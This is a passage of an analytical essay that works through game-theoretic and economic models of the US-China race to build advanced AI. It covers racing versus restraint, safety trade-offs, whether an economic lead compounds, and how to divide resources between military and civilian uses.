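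How much trust a country needs depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their ranking. If q is the probability that the rival restrains itself, restraint is worth −4(1 − q) and racing is worth −q − 3(1 − q), so restraint is better when q is above one half. Katzke and Futerman's example is more favourable to restraint. Each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other side gets 0. (Their printed table fits their text only if the second player's payoff is listed first.) Restraint is better in this example when q is above one ninth, so inspectors who catch many but not all violations might be good enough.

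The trust a country needs before it will hold back depends on how much it loses by racing against a restrained rival, compared with what it loses by being the only one to hold back. In the altered game those two losses are equal, so a country needs even odds that its rival will hold back, however bad mutual racing is for both. They write that the necessary trust falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, which is not quite right.

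Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which building superintelligence is rational. American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own system, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if they don't. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In this example, the 20 per cent chance would rise as soon as the American project began.

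Leaders who trusted their engineers and their own institutions would reject the change from 1 to −1 and would be back in the prisoner's dilemma. That change is the premise most open to doubt, because the people who decide whether to race are likely to be those most confident that they could handle winning. Verification may also be harder than Katzke and Futerman expect. They think a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the largest data centres, but companies now build enormous data centres for civilian customers.

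### Being first

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, show that a single condition separates the two games. The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. Either can accelerate by taking resources away from safety. A cautious country comes first against an accelerating one with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses it c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, whereas mutual caution is also an equilibrium if c is larger.

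Let A be 100, B be 40 and x be 0.3. The gain is 0.2 × (100 − 40), or 12, so a danger of 15 can stop the race but a danger of 10 does not. If the second country could copy the technology quickly, and B rose to 70, the gain would fall to 6 and a danger of 10 could stop the race. The calculation requires both governments to agree on all these numbers. It also treats the danger as the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a government that expects its rival to accelerate has no reason to hold back.

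In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), where the winner takes everything, the harm a disaster would cause has no effect on the decision to deploy AGI. A country that waits is still exposed to whatever its rival builds, so the harm counts equally against deploying and waiting, and cancels out. Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a country that does not strike first avoids the war. The more destructive the war would be, the more a country would have to gain to justify starting it. Fear of disaster can therefore restrain a country only if its restraint would make the disaster less likely, as it would if the rival also held back.

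The assumed value of winning matters just as much. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of chips that could enforce agreements, Aarne and Petrie (2025) estimate that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe might keep two powers in a treaty. They assume that winning is worth about 1.5 times the existing balance of power and that the first to break the treaty has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning. As a rough check, if defeat and catastrophe both count as zero, breaking the treaty is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 before allowing for catastrophe, and keeping it is worth 1. The chance of catastrophe must therefore exceed about 11 per cent for keeping the treaty to be the better choice. If leaders thought winning was worth three times the status quo, that chance would have to exceed about 56 per cent.

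### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to take any value between zero and a maximum μ. Each team chooses how much safety to give up by picking a safety level s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus s wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

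Success is worth 1 to the winning team, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A rival's safe success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

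s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams mean less safety, because each has a smaller chance of winning anyway and so less to lose by taking risks.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
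|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge is dangerous because teams can use it to tell when taking a risk would benefit them. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate. When every team's capability is public, the leader cuts safety only if the runner-up is close behind, which is usually the case with five teams.

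Neither effect always holds. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams reduce the danger, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats several others. At enmity e = 0.5 and μ = 6, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when e and μ are both low.

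*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to keep to a moderate pace, because they can slow down together only if each can see that the other has slowed. Information has the opposite effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the teams choose once and can't reward each other's caution, so knowing more only helps them to compete.

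The assumption about enmity, e, is the weakest part of *Racing to the Precipice*. At e = 1, a team is indifferent between a catastrophe and a competitor's safe success, which is hard to believe of most companies. Halving e to 0.5 cuts the risk of catastrophe for five uninformed teams from 60 to 20 per cent.

There is some evidence, though, that people take risks to avoid losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more. Unsafe choices increased the risk to a participant's own payoff, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The researchers attribute unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, and not only to a taste for risk. But because participants risked only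 their own payoffs, the experiment resembles a company risking its business more than a government risking a catastrophe for everyone.

### Company profit

A company can have reason to cut corners on safety without being hostile to its rivals. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a simple market in which two teams share a fixed benefit in proportion to their speed. Suppose that the market is worth 100, an unsafe team works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, and precautions cost 5. If both teams are safe, each makes 45. If only one drops its precautions, it takes 60 per cent of the market, but gets nothing if it is found out. Dropping precautions is therefore more profitable on average when the chance of being caught is below 25 per cent. This result depends on the size of the market being fixed. If safer products attracted new customers, taking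 precautions could be more profitable even without inspectors.

Catalini and colleagues model a company that deploys AI agents and decides how much to spend on checking their work. The harm from unchecked agents is (1 − τ)(1 − v)L, where L is the number of agents, τ is how well their goals match people's intentions and v is the share of their work that people can verify. With 1,000 agents, τ = 0.9 and v = 0.5, the harm is 50 units. Raising v to 0.8 reduces it to 20.

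Society should pay up to 30 for that improvement, but the company will pay only up to 30ℓ, where ℓ is the share of the harm it bears through lawsuits, insurance or lost reputation. It will spend at most 3 if ℓ is 0.1, and nothing if ℓ is zero. Higher liability would reduce the danger even if the company's home country and another country were still rivals, whereas better relations between the two governments would not change ℓ. The model is difficult to apply because courts and insurers would have to put a price on harms that, by assumption, nobody has verified.

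### When a moratorium serves self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe must be before a selfish state prefers to pause. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. In the model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe reduces each state's payoff by C, which can be greater than 1. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

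A state whose rival is pausing should also pause if

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))L − 1

Here e is 2.718…, L is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and σ is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is small, a sprint is very likely to decide the contest. For equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, racing against a pausing rival raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent, and the threshold for C is about 1.6. A second formula puts the point at which a state should pause even though its rival is racing at about 8.9.

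These thresholds separate three of the "worlds" that Roussel and colleagues describe. If C is below 1.6, both states race (Preemption). If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state should do what it expects the other to do (Trust). If C is above 8.9, both pause (Safe Harmony). Reducing W to 0.7, or doubling σ, lowers the lower threshold from 1.6 to about 0.8.

The fourth world, Subversion, requires unequal states. If the leader would win nine times out of ten, the leader pauses and the laggard races for any C between about 1 and 3.7. The leader would probably win anyway and has little to gain from the risk, while the laggard has no other way to catch up.

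In the model, a moratorium works like a slower and perfectly safe race. When both states pause, one of them still wins, with the same odds as before. A real moratorium might leave both states without superintelligence, or only postpone the risk, and either would change the thresholds.

The other doubtful step is applying the theory to current politics. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see C as high, citing open letters from researchers, American polls and the AI safety institutes founded since 2023. Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment is evidence against this, and the paper has little evidence about what Chinese leaders think.

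### Showing restraint

In all these games, each side knows what the other wants. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, the United States is about to gain an overwhelming advantage from AI, and a rival must decide whether to attack before that happens. An aggressive American government would use the advantage to destroy the rival's independence and a restrained one would not, but the rival can't tell which it faces.

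In the game, the United States first sends a signal. The rival then decides whether to attack, and if there is no war, the United States decides whether to exploit its advantage. Suppose that war reduces each side's payoff by 20, and that exploitation raises an aggressive US government's payoff by 100 and reduces the rival's by 80.

A government cannot prove its good intentions by spending money, because an aggressive government gains more from avoiding an early war than a restrained one does, and so will match any sum the restrained one would pay. A penalty of at least 100 that falls only on a government that breaks its word can work. The rival still learns nothing about American intentions, but it no longer needs to, because even an aggressive government would gain nothing from exploitation. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips as a deposit in a country it does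 not control, and lose them if it broke its promise.

The penalty has to matter to the United States when it is strongest, which is when the scheme is most likely to fail. A dominant power might not care about its reputation, might find sums that are large today trivial, or might take the chips back by force. Governments also change. If p is the probability that a restrained government later turns aggressive, the rival stays peaceful only while 80p is below 20, so a one in four chance is enough to provoke war.

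Patell and Guest consider these conditions unrealistically harsh, because a real rival would doubt that the advantage was possible or that the United States would get it. If the rival thought the United States had only a 30 per cent chance of getting the advantage, the rival's expected loss would be 24p, and it would stay peaceful until p reached 83 per cent.

### States are not single actors

Most of the models treat a country as a single actor with one goal. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026) sums up the popular case for racing as the belief that if "we" don't build AGI, "they" will, and notes that "they" can mean DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI or China. But a company that fears losing customers to a rival in San Francisco has different incentives from a government that fears a foreign army.

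Abraham and colleagues assume that governments steer their companies' choices. This assumption matters in a second version of their model, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn something in the meantime. In the earlier example, a shared danger of 15 was enough to make mutual caution stable. With the same danger and a one in ten chance that AGI arrives in each round, caution breaks down if accelerating earns as little as 0.34 more per round than caution does, on a scale where AGI is worth 100. The company collects those interim earnings, while the danger falls on everyone, so a government that preferred caution would have to overrule its companies as well as persuade its rival.

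An economics ministry wants growth and jobs, while an army wants equipment that works under fire. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a president facing an election every four years may reject a policy that suits the country in the long run. The Pentagon's disputes with AI companies show that even close partners can want different things. Foreign observers may miss these divisions. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military analysts treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company's laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

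These actors are also competing in different races. Bego separates the race to the frontier (building the most advanced AI) from the race towards diffusion (spreading AI through the economy) and the race towards application (finding uses for it). The frontier race rewards huge spending on chips, electricity and a few hundred sought-after researchers. Diffusion requires cheap models, good networks and trained staff in ordinary firms, while application requires engineers who know a particular hospital, factory or regiment. Bego thinks that China and smaller countries are better placed for diffusion and application than for the frontier. Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* counts at least five races between the United States and China, and treats AI adoption in national security organisations as separate from adoption in the economy.

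Which country leads depends on what the race is assumed to be for. American companies are building their data centres in pursuit of AGI, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. China has a reputation for adopting AI faster, but CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that surveys contradict one another and that the answer varies with the criteria used. In one survey from July 2024, 83 per cent of Chinese organisations said they used generative AI, against 65 per cent of American ones. On the battlefield, CEPA's *Who is winning the AI race* names Ukraine the fastest adopter and reports that AI has raised the success rate of its drone strikes from as low as 20 per cent to as high as 80 per cent.

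The value of ψ probably differs between the races too. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that much of the competition is over platforms and innovation, where several countries can win at once. If Chinese hospitals diagnose cancer earlier with AI, Americans lose nothing, so ψ for that use is close to zero, but it may be close to one for software that guides missiles. A treaty that paused the race to superintelligence would therefore not stop the race for military applications, because armies could keep fitting existing models to their drones.

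## Whether an economic lead in AI lasts

Several of these games give a large prize to the country that develops advanced AI first. The prize is much smaller if the other country can catch up within a year or two, so the case for racing depends on how long a lead lasts. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for RAND, models how a country's lead could shrink or grow.

A decisive economic advantage is a lead in AI that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Sytsma introduced the term as an economic counterpart to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to allow "complete world domination". A country could have a decisive economic advantage without wanting to dominate others.

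The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, each of which could be a country or an alliance. They differ in the quality of their AI, how widely their economies use it, and the hardware available to run it. Sytsma assumes that both blocs have AGI that can replace human workers in any task and stays under its owners' control.

### The gap in income

The gap in income per person is

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

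Each Δ is the log of the leader's value minus the log of the follower's, so adding gaps is the same as multiplying ratios. Technology quality, x, raises the output of all workers, human or artificial. Deployment, z, is the amount of AI labour the economy uses alongside its people. For example, an economy with one AI agent per worker, each as productive as a person, has twice the labour it would have without AI. Capital per person, κ (kappa), includes buildings and machines, and α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3.

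Suppose better technology makes the leader's labour 20 per cent more productive, and wider use of AI gives it 25 per cent more labour. The leader then has 1.2 × 1.25, or 1.5, times the follower's effective labour. While the two blocs have the same capital per person, the leader's income is 1.5 to the power 0.7, or 1.33, times the follower's. Investors then put more capital where labour is more productive, and the income ratio rises to 1.5. This adjustment is immediate in half of Sytsma's simulations and takes years in the other half.

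### Three ways a lead can feed on itself

Three equations describe how the gaps change, with h standing for hardware capacity, such as chips, data centres and electricity:

dΔx/dt = φ + λxΔx + β × min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
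| λx | How fast a technology lead shrinks (if negative) or feeds on itself (if positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the use of AI improves its quality | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI leads to wider use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How strongly an income lead increases investment in hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
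| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

The "min" and "max" terms represent hardware shortages. A bloc can't learn from AI systems it doesn't have the chips to run, so when the leader's deployment gap exceeds its hardware gap, only the hardware gap counts towards learning. The shortage also reduces deployment.

The first feedback loop is self-improving technology. Normally λx is negative, because rivals copy ideas and hire each other's engineers. When λx is −0.14, half of a technology lead disappears in about five years. But if the leader's AI is good enough to help design its successor, λx could be positive, and the lead would grow by itself. Researchers call the extreme version an intelligence explosion.

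Learning from deployment works through β and ρ together. When companies use AI widely, they gain data and experience that improve it, and as it improves, more companies use it. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel.

In the third loop, the leader reinvests its extra income in hardware. More data centres allow more deployment, which improves the technology and brings in more income. A chip shortage slows both blocs at first, but the richer bloc can pay to overcome it sooner, so the shortage may protect that bloc's lead.

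### Testing whether a lead grows

The head start eventually fades, and φ, ξ and ψ go to zero. If hardware is plentiful, the outcome then depends only on the first two equations, which have the same form and stability test as Richardson's equations for two armed rivals. If λx and λz are both negative, the gaps close when βρ is less than λxλz and widen when it is more. So the lead grows if technology and deployment reinforce each other faster than copying and adoption reduce them.

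Sytsma gives parameter values for several illustrative cases. In the "scaling wall", AI stops improving much with size and ideas spread quickly. β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1, while λx and λz are both −0.25. The lead disappears because βρ (0.005) is smaller than λxλz (0.0625). In the "development flywheel", β and ρ are both 0.9, and λx and λz are both −0.2. The lead grows because βρ (0.81) is larger than λxλz (0.04), even though technology leaks to the follower almost as fast as in the scaling wall.

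Suppose that in both cases the leader starts about 10 per cent ahead in technology and in deployment. With plentiful hardware and fast-moving capital, its income as a multiple of the follower's would be:

| Year | Scaling wall | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 5.12 |
| 5 | 1.09 | 752 |

The last figure is absurd as a prediction. It arises because the equations are linear in logarithms and nothing in them slows the gap's growth as it widens. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, the gap could level off at a very large size instead of growing without limit.

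Hardware shortages are the main brake in the model, and they change the test. The comparison is now between βμ and λx(λh + μ), because the lead has to pass through income and investment before it reaches deployment. Sytsma's "stable gap" case gives different results under the two tests:

| Case | βρ and λxλz | Plentiful hardware | βμ and λx(λh + μ) | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 and 0.0625 | Lead shrinks | 0.0005 and 0.06 | Lead shrinks |
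| Stable gap | 0.08 and 0.0225 | Lead grows | 0.01 and 0.015 | Lead shrinks |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 and 0.04 | Lead grows | 0.09 and 0.02 | Lead grows |

The stable gap depends on chips being scarce. The flywheel diverges with or without a shortage, but a shortage slows it, so the logarithm of the gap doubles about every four and a half years instead of every year. Slow-moving capital has a milder effect. It delays the growth of the income gap but can't stop a lead that is already self-reinforcing.

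### The 4,000 simulations

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges above. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and each run covered 20 years.

The lead eventually disappeared in about 21 per cent of runs. In another 28 per cent it grew, but so slowly that the leader's income was on average only about 30 per cent higher than the follower's after 20 years. In the remaining 51 per cent, or 2,024 runs, the leader became at least a hundred times richer than the follower. To do so, its economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. By comparison, in Scharre's example from the nineteenth century, Britain and Germany took 60 years to roughly double their output per person relative to Russia's.

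With fast-moving capital, lengthening the head start from three months to two years raised the share of runs that reached the hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 per cent. The share in which the lead disappeared hardly changed. In this model, a head start affects how far the blocs move apart, but whether they move apart at all depends on the feedback.

Of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) had self-improving technology, meaning a positive λx. Reinvestment in hardware accounted for 80 of the others and the development flywheel for only two, partly because a fast enough flywheel soon runs short of chips. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports that the gap also opened sooner with self-improvement, after a median of about 10 years and in some runs only three, compared with a median of about 14.5 years in the rest.

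These percentages are shares of random draws, not real-world probabilities. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and five-eighths of that range is positive. Since every positive value makes the lead self-reinforcing, about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs diverged because of the range Sytsma chose. Separating the two groups is more informative. About 78 per cent of the runs with self-improving technology reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of those without it. The headline figure of one half is mostly an average of these two rates, weighted according to the range Sytsma assumed for λx.

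The upper limit of 0.50 is also sensitive to its assumptions. Sytsma starts from an estimate that software progress doubles the effective computing power available to AI about every six months, and supposes that automating AI research would make this four times as fast. Sytsma also assumes that half of that progress matters for technology quality, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader instead of spreading to the follower. Multiplying these gives 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down. If only a twentieth of the speed-up stayed with the leader, the limit would be about 0.1. Only a quarter of the range would then be positive, and the share of runs with a hundredfold gap would probably fall below a quarter as well.

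Some of the other ranges are better supported by evidence. The range for λz is based on the spread of smartphones, which went from 10 to 50 per cent of users in four years, and the range for λh is based on how long it takes to build chip factories and data centres. But Sytsma found no empirical precedent for β and ρ, which decide the outcome when technology doesn't improve itself, and used the full range from zero to one for both.

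In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes the assumption that AI can fully replace any worker and finds that a decisive advantage is still possible. The feedback is weaker, however, because deploying more AI adds less to output as long as human labour still matters.

### Late intervention by the follower

Sytsma next took the runs that had ended in a hundredfold gap and let the follower respond once the leader was five times richer. One policy, "full-stack denial", tries to slow the leader's research and restrict its supply of hardware. The other, "ecosystem containment", tries to keep the leader's AI out of other markets through technical standards and procurement rules. The table gives the percentage of these runs in which the follower avoided a hundredfold gap by year 20:

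| Policy | Strength | With self-improving technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0 | 30.1 |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2 | 67.5 |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5 | 92.8 |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3 | 9.6 |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6 | 14.5 |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8 | 19.3 |

Denial works well against reinvestment in hardware because it weakens several links in that loop. It does little against self-improvement, partly because Sytsma limited how strong the policy could be. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, while the positive values in the simulations average about 0.25. A policy that stopped the leader's research would do better. The right-hand column is based on only about 80 runs.

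Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-improving technology reasonably well, since strong denial succeeds in about a quarter of them if the follower acts early, but much less often later. It fits the other runs less well. In those, strong denial works about equally well over a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it succeeds three times as often as weak denial.

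These results are also hard to reconcile with the definition of a decisive economic advantage. If the follower can still prevent an extreme gap 93 per cent of the time when it is five times poorer, the leader's advantage was not decisive in the ordinary sense. In practice, Sytsma applies the term to any run in which the lead is self-reinforcing, including runs where the leader ends up only 30 per cent richer.

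It is unclear who could carry out full-stack denial. The policy resembles American export controls on chips, but the United States imposed those as the leader. A follower could do the same only if the leader depended on it for something essential.

### Spreading a technology through the economy

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries overtake their rivals by spreading a general-purpose technology through their economies, which may take decades. He thinks it mostly doesn't matter who invents the technology. The older "leading-sector" theory holds that a country rises by dominating innovation in a new, fast-growing industry.

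Ding's cases come from three industrial revolutions. Britain led the first because mechanisation spread across many of its industries. In the second, Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread more widely through the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s. Ding gives much of the credit in each case to institutions that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers, from evening lectures at British mechanics' institutes to American computer science degrees.

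In Sytsma's terms, Ding argues that λx is strongly negative and that the lasting gap is in deployment. But the model can't represent the most important possibility Ding raises, a follower that is permanently better at adopting technology. Every head start in the simulations favours the leader and fades. If the follower had a small but permanent adoption advantage in the scaling-wall case, with ξ fixed at −0.05, the leader's early advantage would disappear and the follower would end up about 30 per cent richer per person.

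*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects four reviews and a reply by Ding. Daniel Drezner points out that Ding's theory is hard to use in advance, since a government may not know which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Ding answers that patents offer early clues, such as how many fields mention a technology. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask how to tell which training institutions work without judging them by whether the country succeeded. They also ask whether AI might be an exception, because it replaces workers and so could drive its own spread.

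Wei and Solingen's question concerns the main disagreement between Ding and Sytsma. If hospitals and factories need skilled people to fit AI into their work, training is the bottleneck and a lead in the best models will have limited economic effect. Sytsma assumes that AI can do this work itself, which would remove the bottleneck, and ρ could then be much higher than it was for electricity.

David Kang argues more simply that Japan failed to overtake the United States because it had too few people. China has about four times the American population, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, because a state with a large population has to spend much of its income on welfare and domestic security. By that standard Japan came close in the early 1990s, when its output per person reached about 85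 per cent of the American level and its economy 71 per cent of the American size. China's economy is now about 65 per cent of the American size.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Evidence on the quality of AI models suggests that leads erode. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as quoted by Business Today (2026), found that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". The best American model was 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. By the research group Epoch AI's measure, the United States has kept the lead, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind since 2023 and never more than 14. Both findings can be true, because a follower may need several months to close even a small gap in test scores.

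A self-reinforcing technology lead should make that delay longer over time, and these figures show no sign of it. But most of them date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so they would not reflect any later change. Epoch AI also finds that the best models' scores have risen at a constant rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. This is weak evidence about λx in either direction, because λx describes the gap between two countries, and both could speed up together.

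Copying a capability also becomes cheaper once someone has demonstrated it. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, attributes this to better hardware, more efficient algorithms and the spread of knowledge. But a follower could cheaply reproduce last year's best model every year and never catch up with the leader.

The gap in hardware is wide and may be growing. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, cites estimates that four American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion. Another estimate puts the Chinese total at up to $98 billion, so the American lead was roughly fourfold to ninefold. The forecasts Luong cites for 2026 had American spending rising above $400 billion and Chinese spending staying flat.

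These sums do not yet show that the reinvestment loop is working, though Sytsma could cite them as its beginning. American companies have paid for many of their data centres with earnings from older businesses and money from investors, in the hope of future income from AI. The extra hardware has also produced only a modest lead in quality. According to Luong, xAI used about 33 times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max, its Chinese competitor. If more hardware greatly improved the technology, the quality gap should be larger. The hardware may still matter more for running AI across the economy than for training it.

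Deployment is the hardest gap to judge. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to strengthen many sectors of the economy and are not aiming for AGI. This is close to what Ding would advise. Luong argues that China's free or cheap models help it use AI in this way. In January 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 had the same score as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a general index of ability at a quarter of the price, $1.20 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Chinese factories that adopt such models collect data on physical work, which could improve the models. American export controls do little to interrupt this process, because they mainly restrict the advanced chips used to train the largest models.

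If Luong is right, the development flywheel may favour the country behind in technology. But Luong says only that these advantages may compound, and does not measure how much factory data improves the models. Robots would collect much of that data, and they were still clumsy in the spring. Caixin Global (2026) reports from Stanford's index that China leads in robots, but that robots succeeded in only 12 per cent of real-world tasks.

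Ding still expects the United States to spread AI faster because it has more software engineers and AI specialists across its economy. CSIS adds that Google, Microsoft and Amazon hold more than half of the world's cloud market, and that relatively few Chinese companies use the cloud, which makes it harder to roll out upgrades to them. However, companies with access to upgrades may not use them. Ding also warns that the United States could damage its position by turning away Chinese students, who add to its supply of engineers.

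Sytsma argues that the narrowing gap in quality doesn't settle the economic question. The Chinese company DeepSeek nearly matched the best American models in January 2025 through efficiency, and the American lead in data centres remained. This is a fair point, but the argument for a decisive advantage then depends on the reinvestment loop, which produced only 80 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps.

### From income to military power

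Sytsma's model contains no armed forces, so the leader can use its extra income to build capital and hardware but not military power. Sytsma calls the step from economic to military dominance an open question that depends on institutions, deterrence and strategic choice.

An extreme gap would make that step easier. If one of two equally populous countries were a hundred times richer, the richer one could match the other's entire economic output with 1 per cent of its own. Most plausible gaps are much smaller, and Sytsma's formula measures them per person, whereas an army's budget depends on the size of the whole economy. On Kang's and Ding's figures, American output per person is already about six times China's, largely for reasons unrelated to AI, but the American economy is only about one and a half times as large. In the simulations, the follower waits for a fivefold gap before responding.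 A Chinese government that did the same would first have to work out how much of the gap came from AI.

Rich countries also differ in how much power they seek. Japan was nearly as rich per person as the United States in the early 1990s, yet Kang notes that even Shinzo Abe, a later prime minister reputed to be tough on China, did not change its pacifist constitution or radically increase its defence spending. Wealth can also bring influence without being turned into military power. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that over the past decade, countries with greater economic and financial resources could better shape the balance of power, sometimes by controlling a few critical points in the world economy.

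A country's strength in military AI depends on more than the size of its economy. A country that has twice its rival's income but spends half as large a share of it on military AI has the same budget as its rival, and its forces may be slower to adopt the technology.

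## Dividing resources between commercial and military AI

Economists call the choice between military and civilian production "guns versus butter". If a country already employs all its workers and machines, it can make more of one only by making less of the other. Suppose each AI engineer can finish either one commercial or one military project a year. Moving 100 engineers from companies to the army then produces 100 more military projects a year and 100 fewer commercial ones. In practice, the army gains less from each additional engineer, because the first to move will be those who already know something about military technology such as radar, while the last may know only about commercial uses such as advertising.

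When some resources are idle, a country can produce more military and civilian goods at the same time. *The Economics of War* (Chakraborty, 2026) begins with this case. A weapons order puts people to work, and they spend their wages on other goods. If people spend 60 cents of each after-tax dollar, taxes take a quarter of income, and companies invest 10 cents for each extra dollar of output, then a dollar of military spending raises total output by 1/(1 − 0.6 × 0.75 − 0.1), or about $2.20. But AI engineers and advanced chips were not idle in 2026, so this is a poor argument for spending more on military AI.

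AI is dual-use, so it does not fit neatly into the choice between guns and butter. Commercial investment in AI produces mostly civilian goods, but perhaps also a small amount of military capability.

### Military spending and growth

Chakraborty goes on to model how military spending affects growth in the long run. Let m be the share of national output that goes to the armed forces for all purposes, not only AI. Output equals the country's stock of capital multiplied by its productivity, which is

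A = A₀(1 + φm − χm²)

Here A₀ is productivity with no military spending. The term φm is the benefit from military research that has civilian uses. The term χm² is the damage from secrecy, over-specialisation and the loss of scientists to military work. This damage grows faster than the benefit as m rises.

Military spending also leaves less output for civilians to invest. If they invest a share i of what remains, and a share δ of the capital stock wears out each year, the economy grows at the rate

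g = iA₀(1 − m)(1 + φm − χm²) − δ

When m is small, the product of the two brackets is roughly 1 + (φ − 1)m, so a small amount of military spending raises growth only if φ is greater than 1. Each percentage point of output that goes to the armed forces reduces investment by 1 per cent, so it has to raise productivity by more than 1 per cent for growth to increase.

With φ = 2 and χ = 5, the brackets multiply out to 1 + m − 7m² + 5m³. This is largest where 1 − 14m + 15m² = 0, which gives a military share of about 8 per cent. Chakraborty's own values, φ = 5 and χ = 60, put the best share at about 3 per cent. With Chakraborty's other settings (i = 0.2, A₀ = 0.3 and δ = 0.05), annual growth would be:

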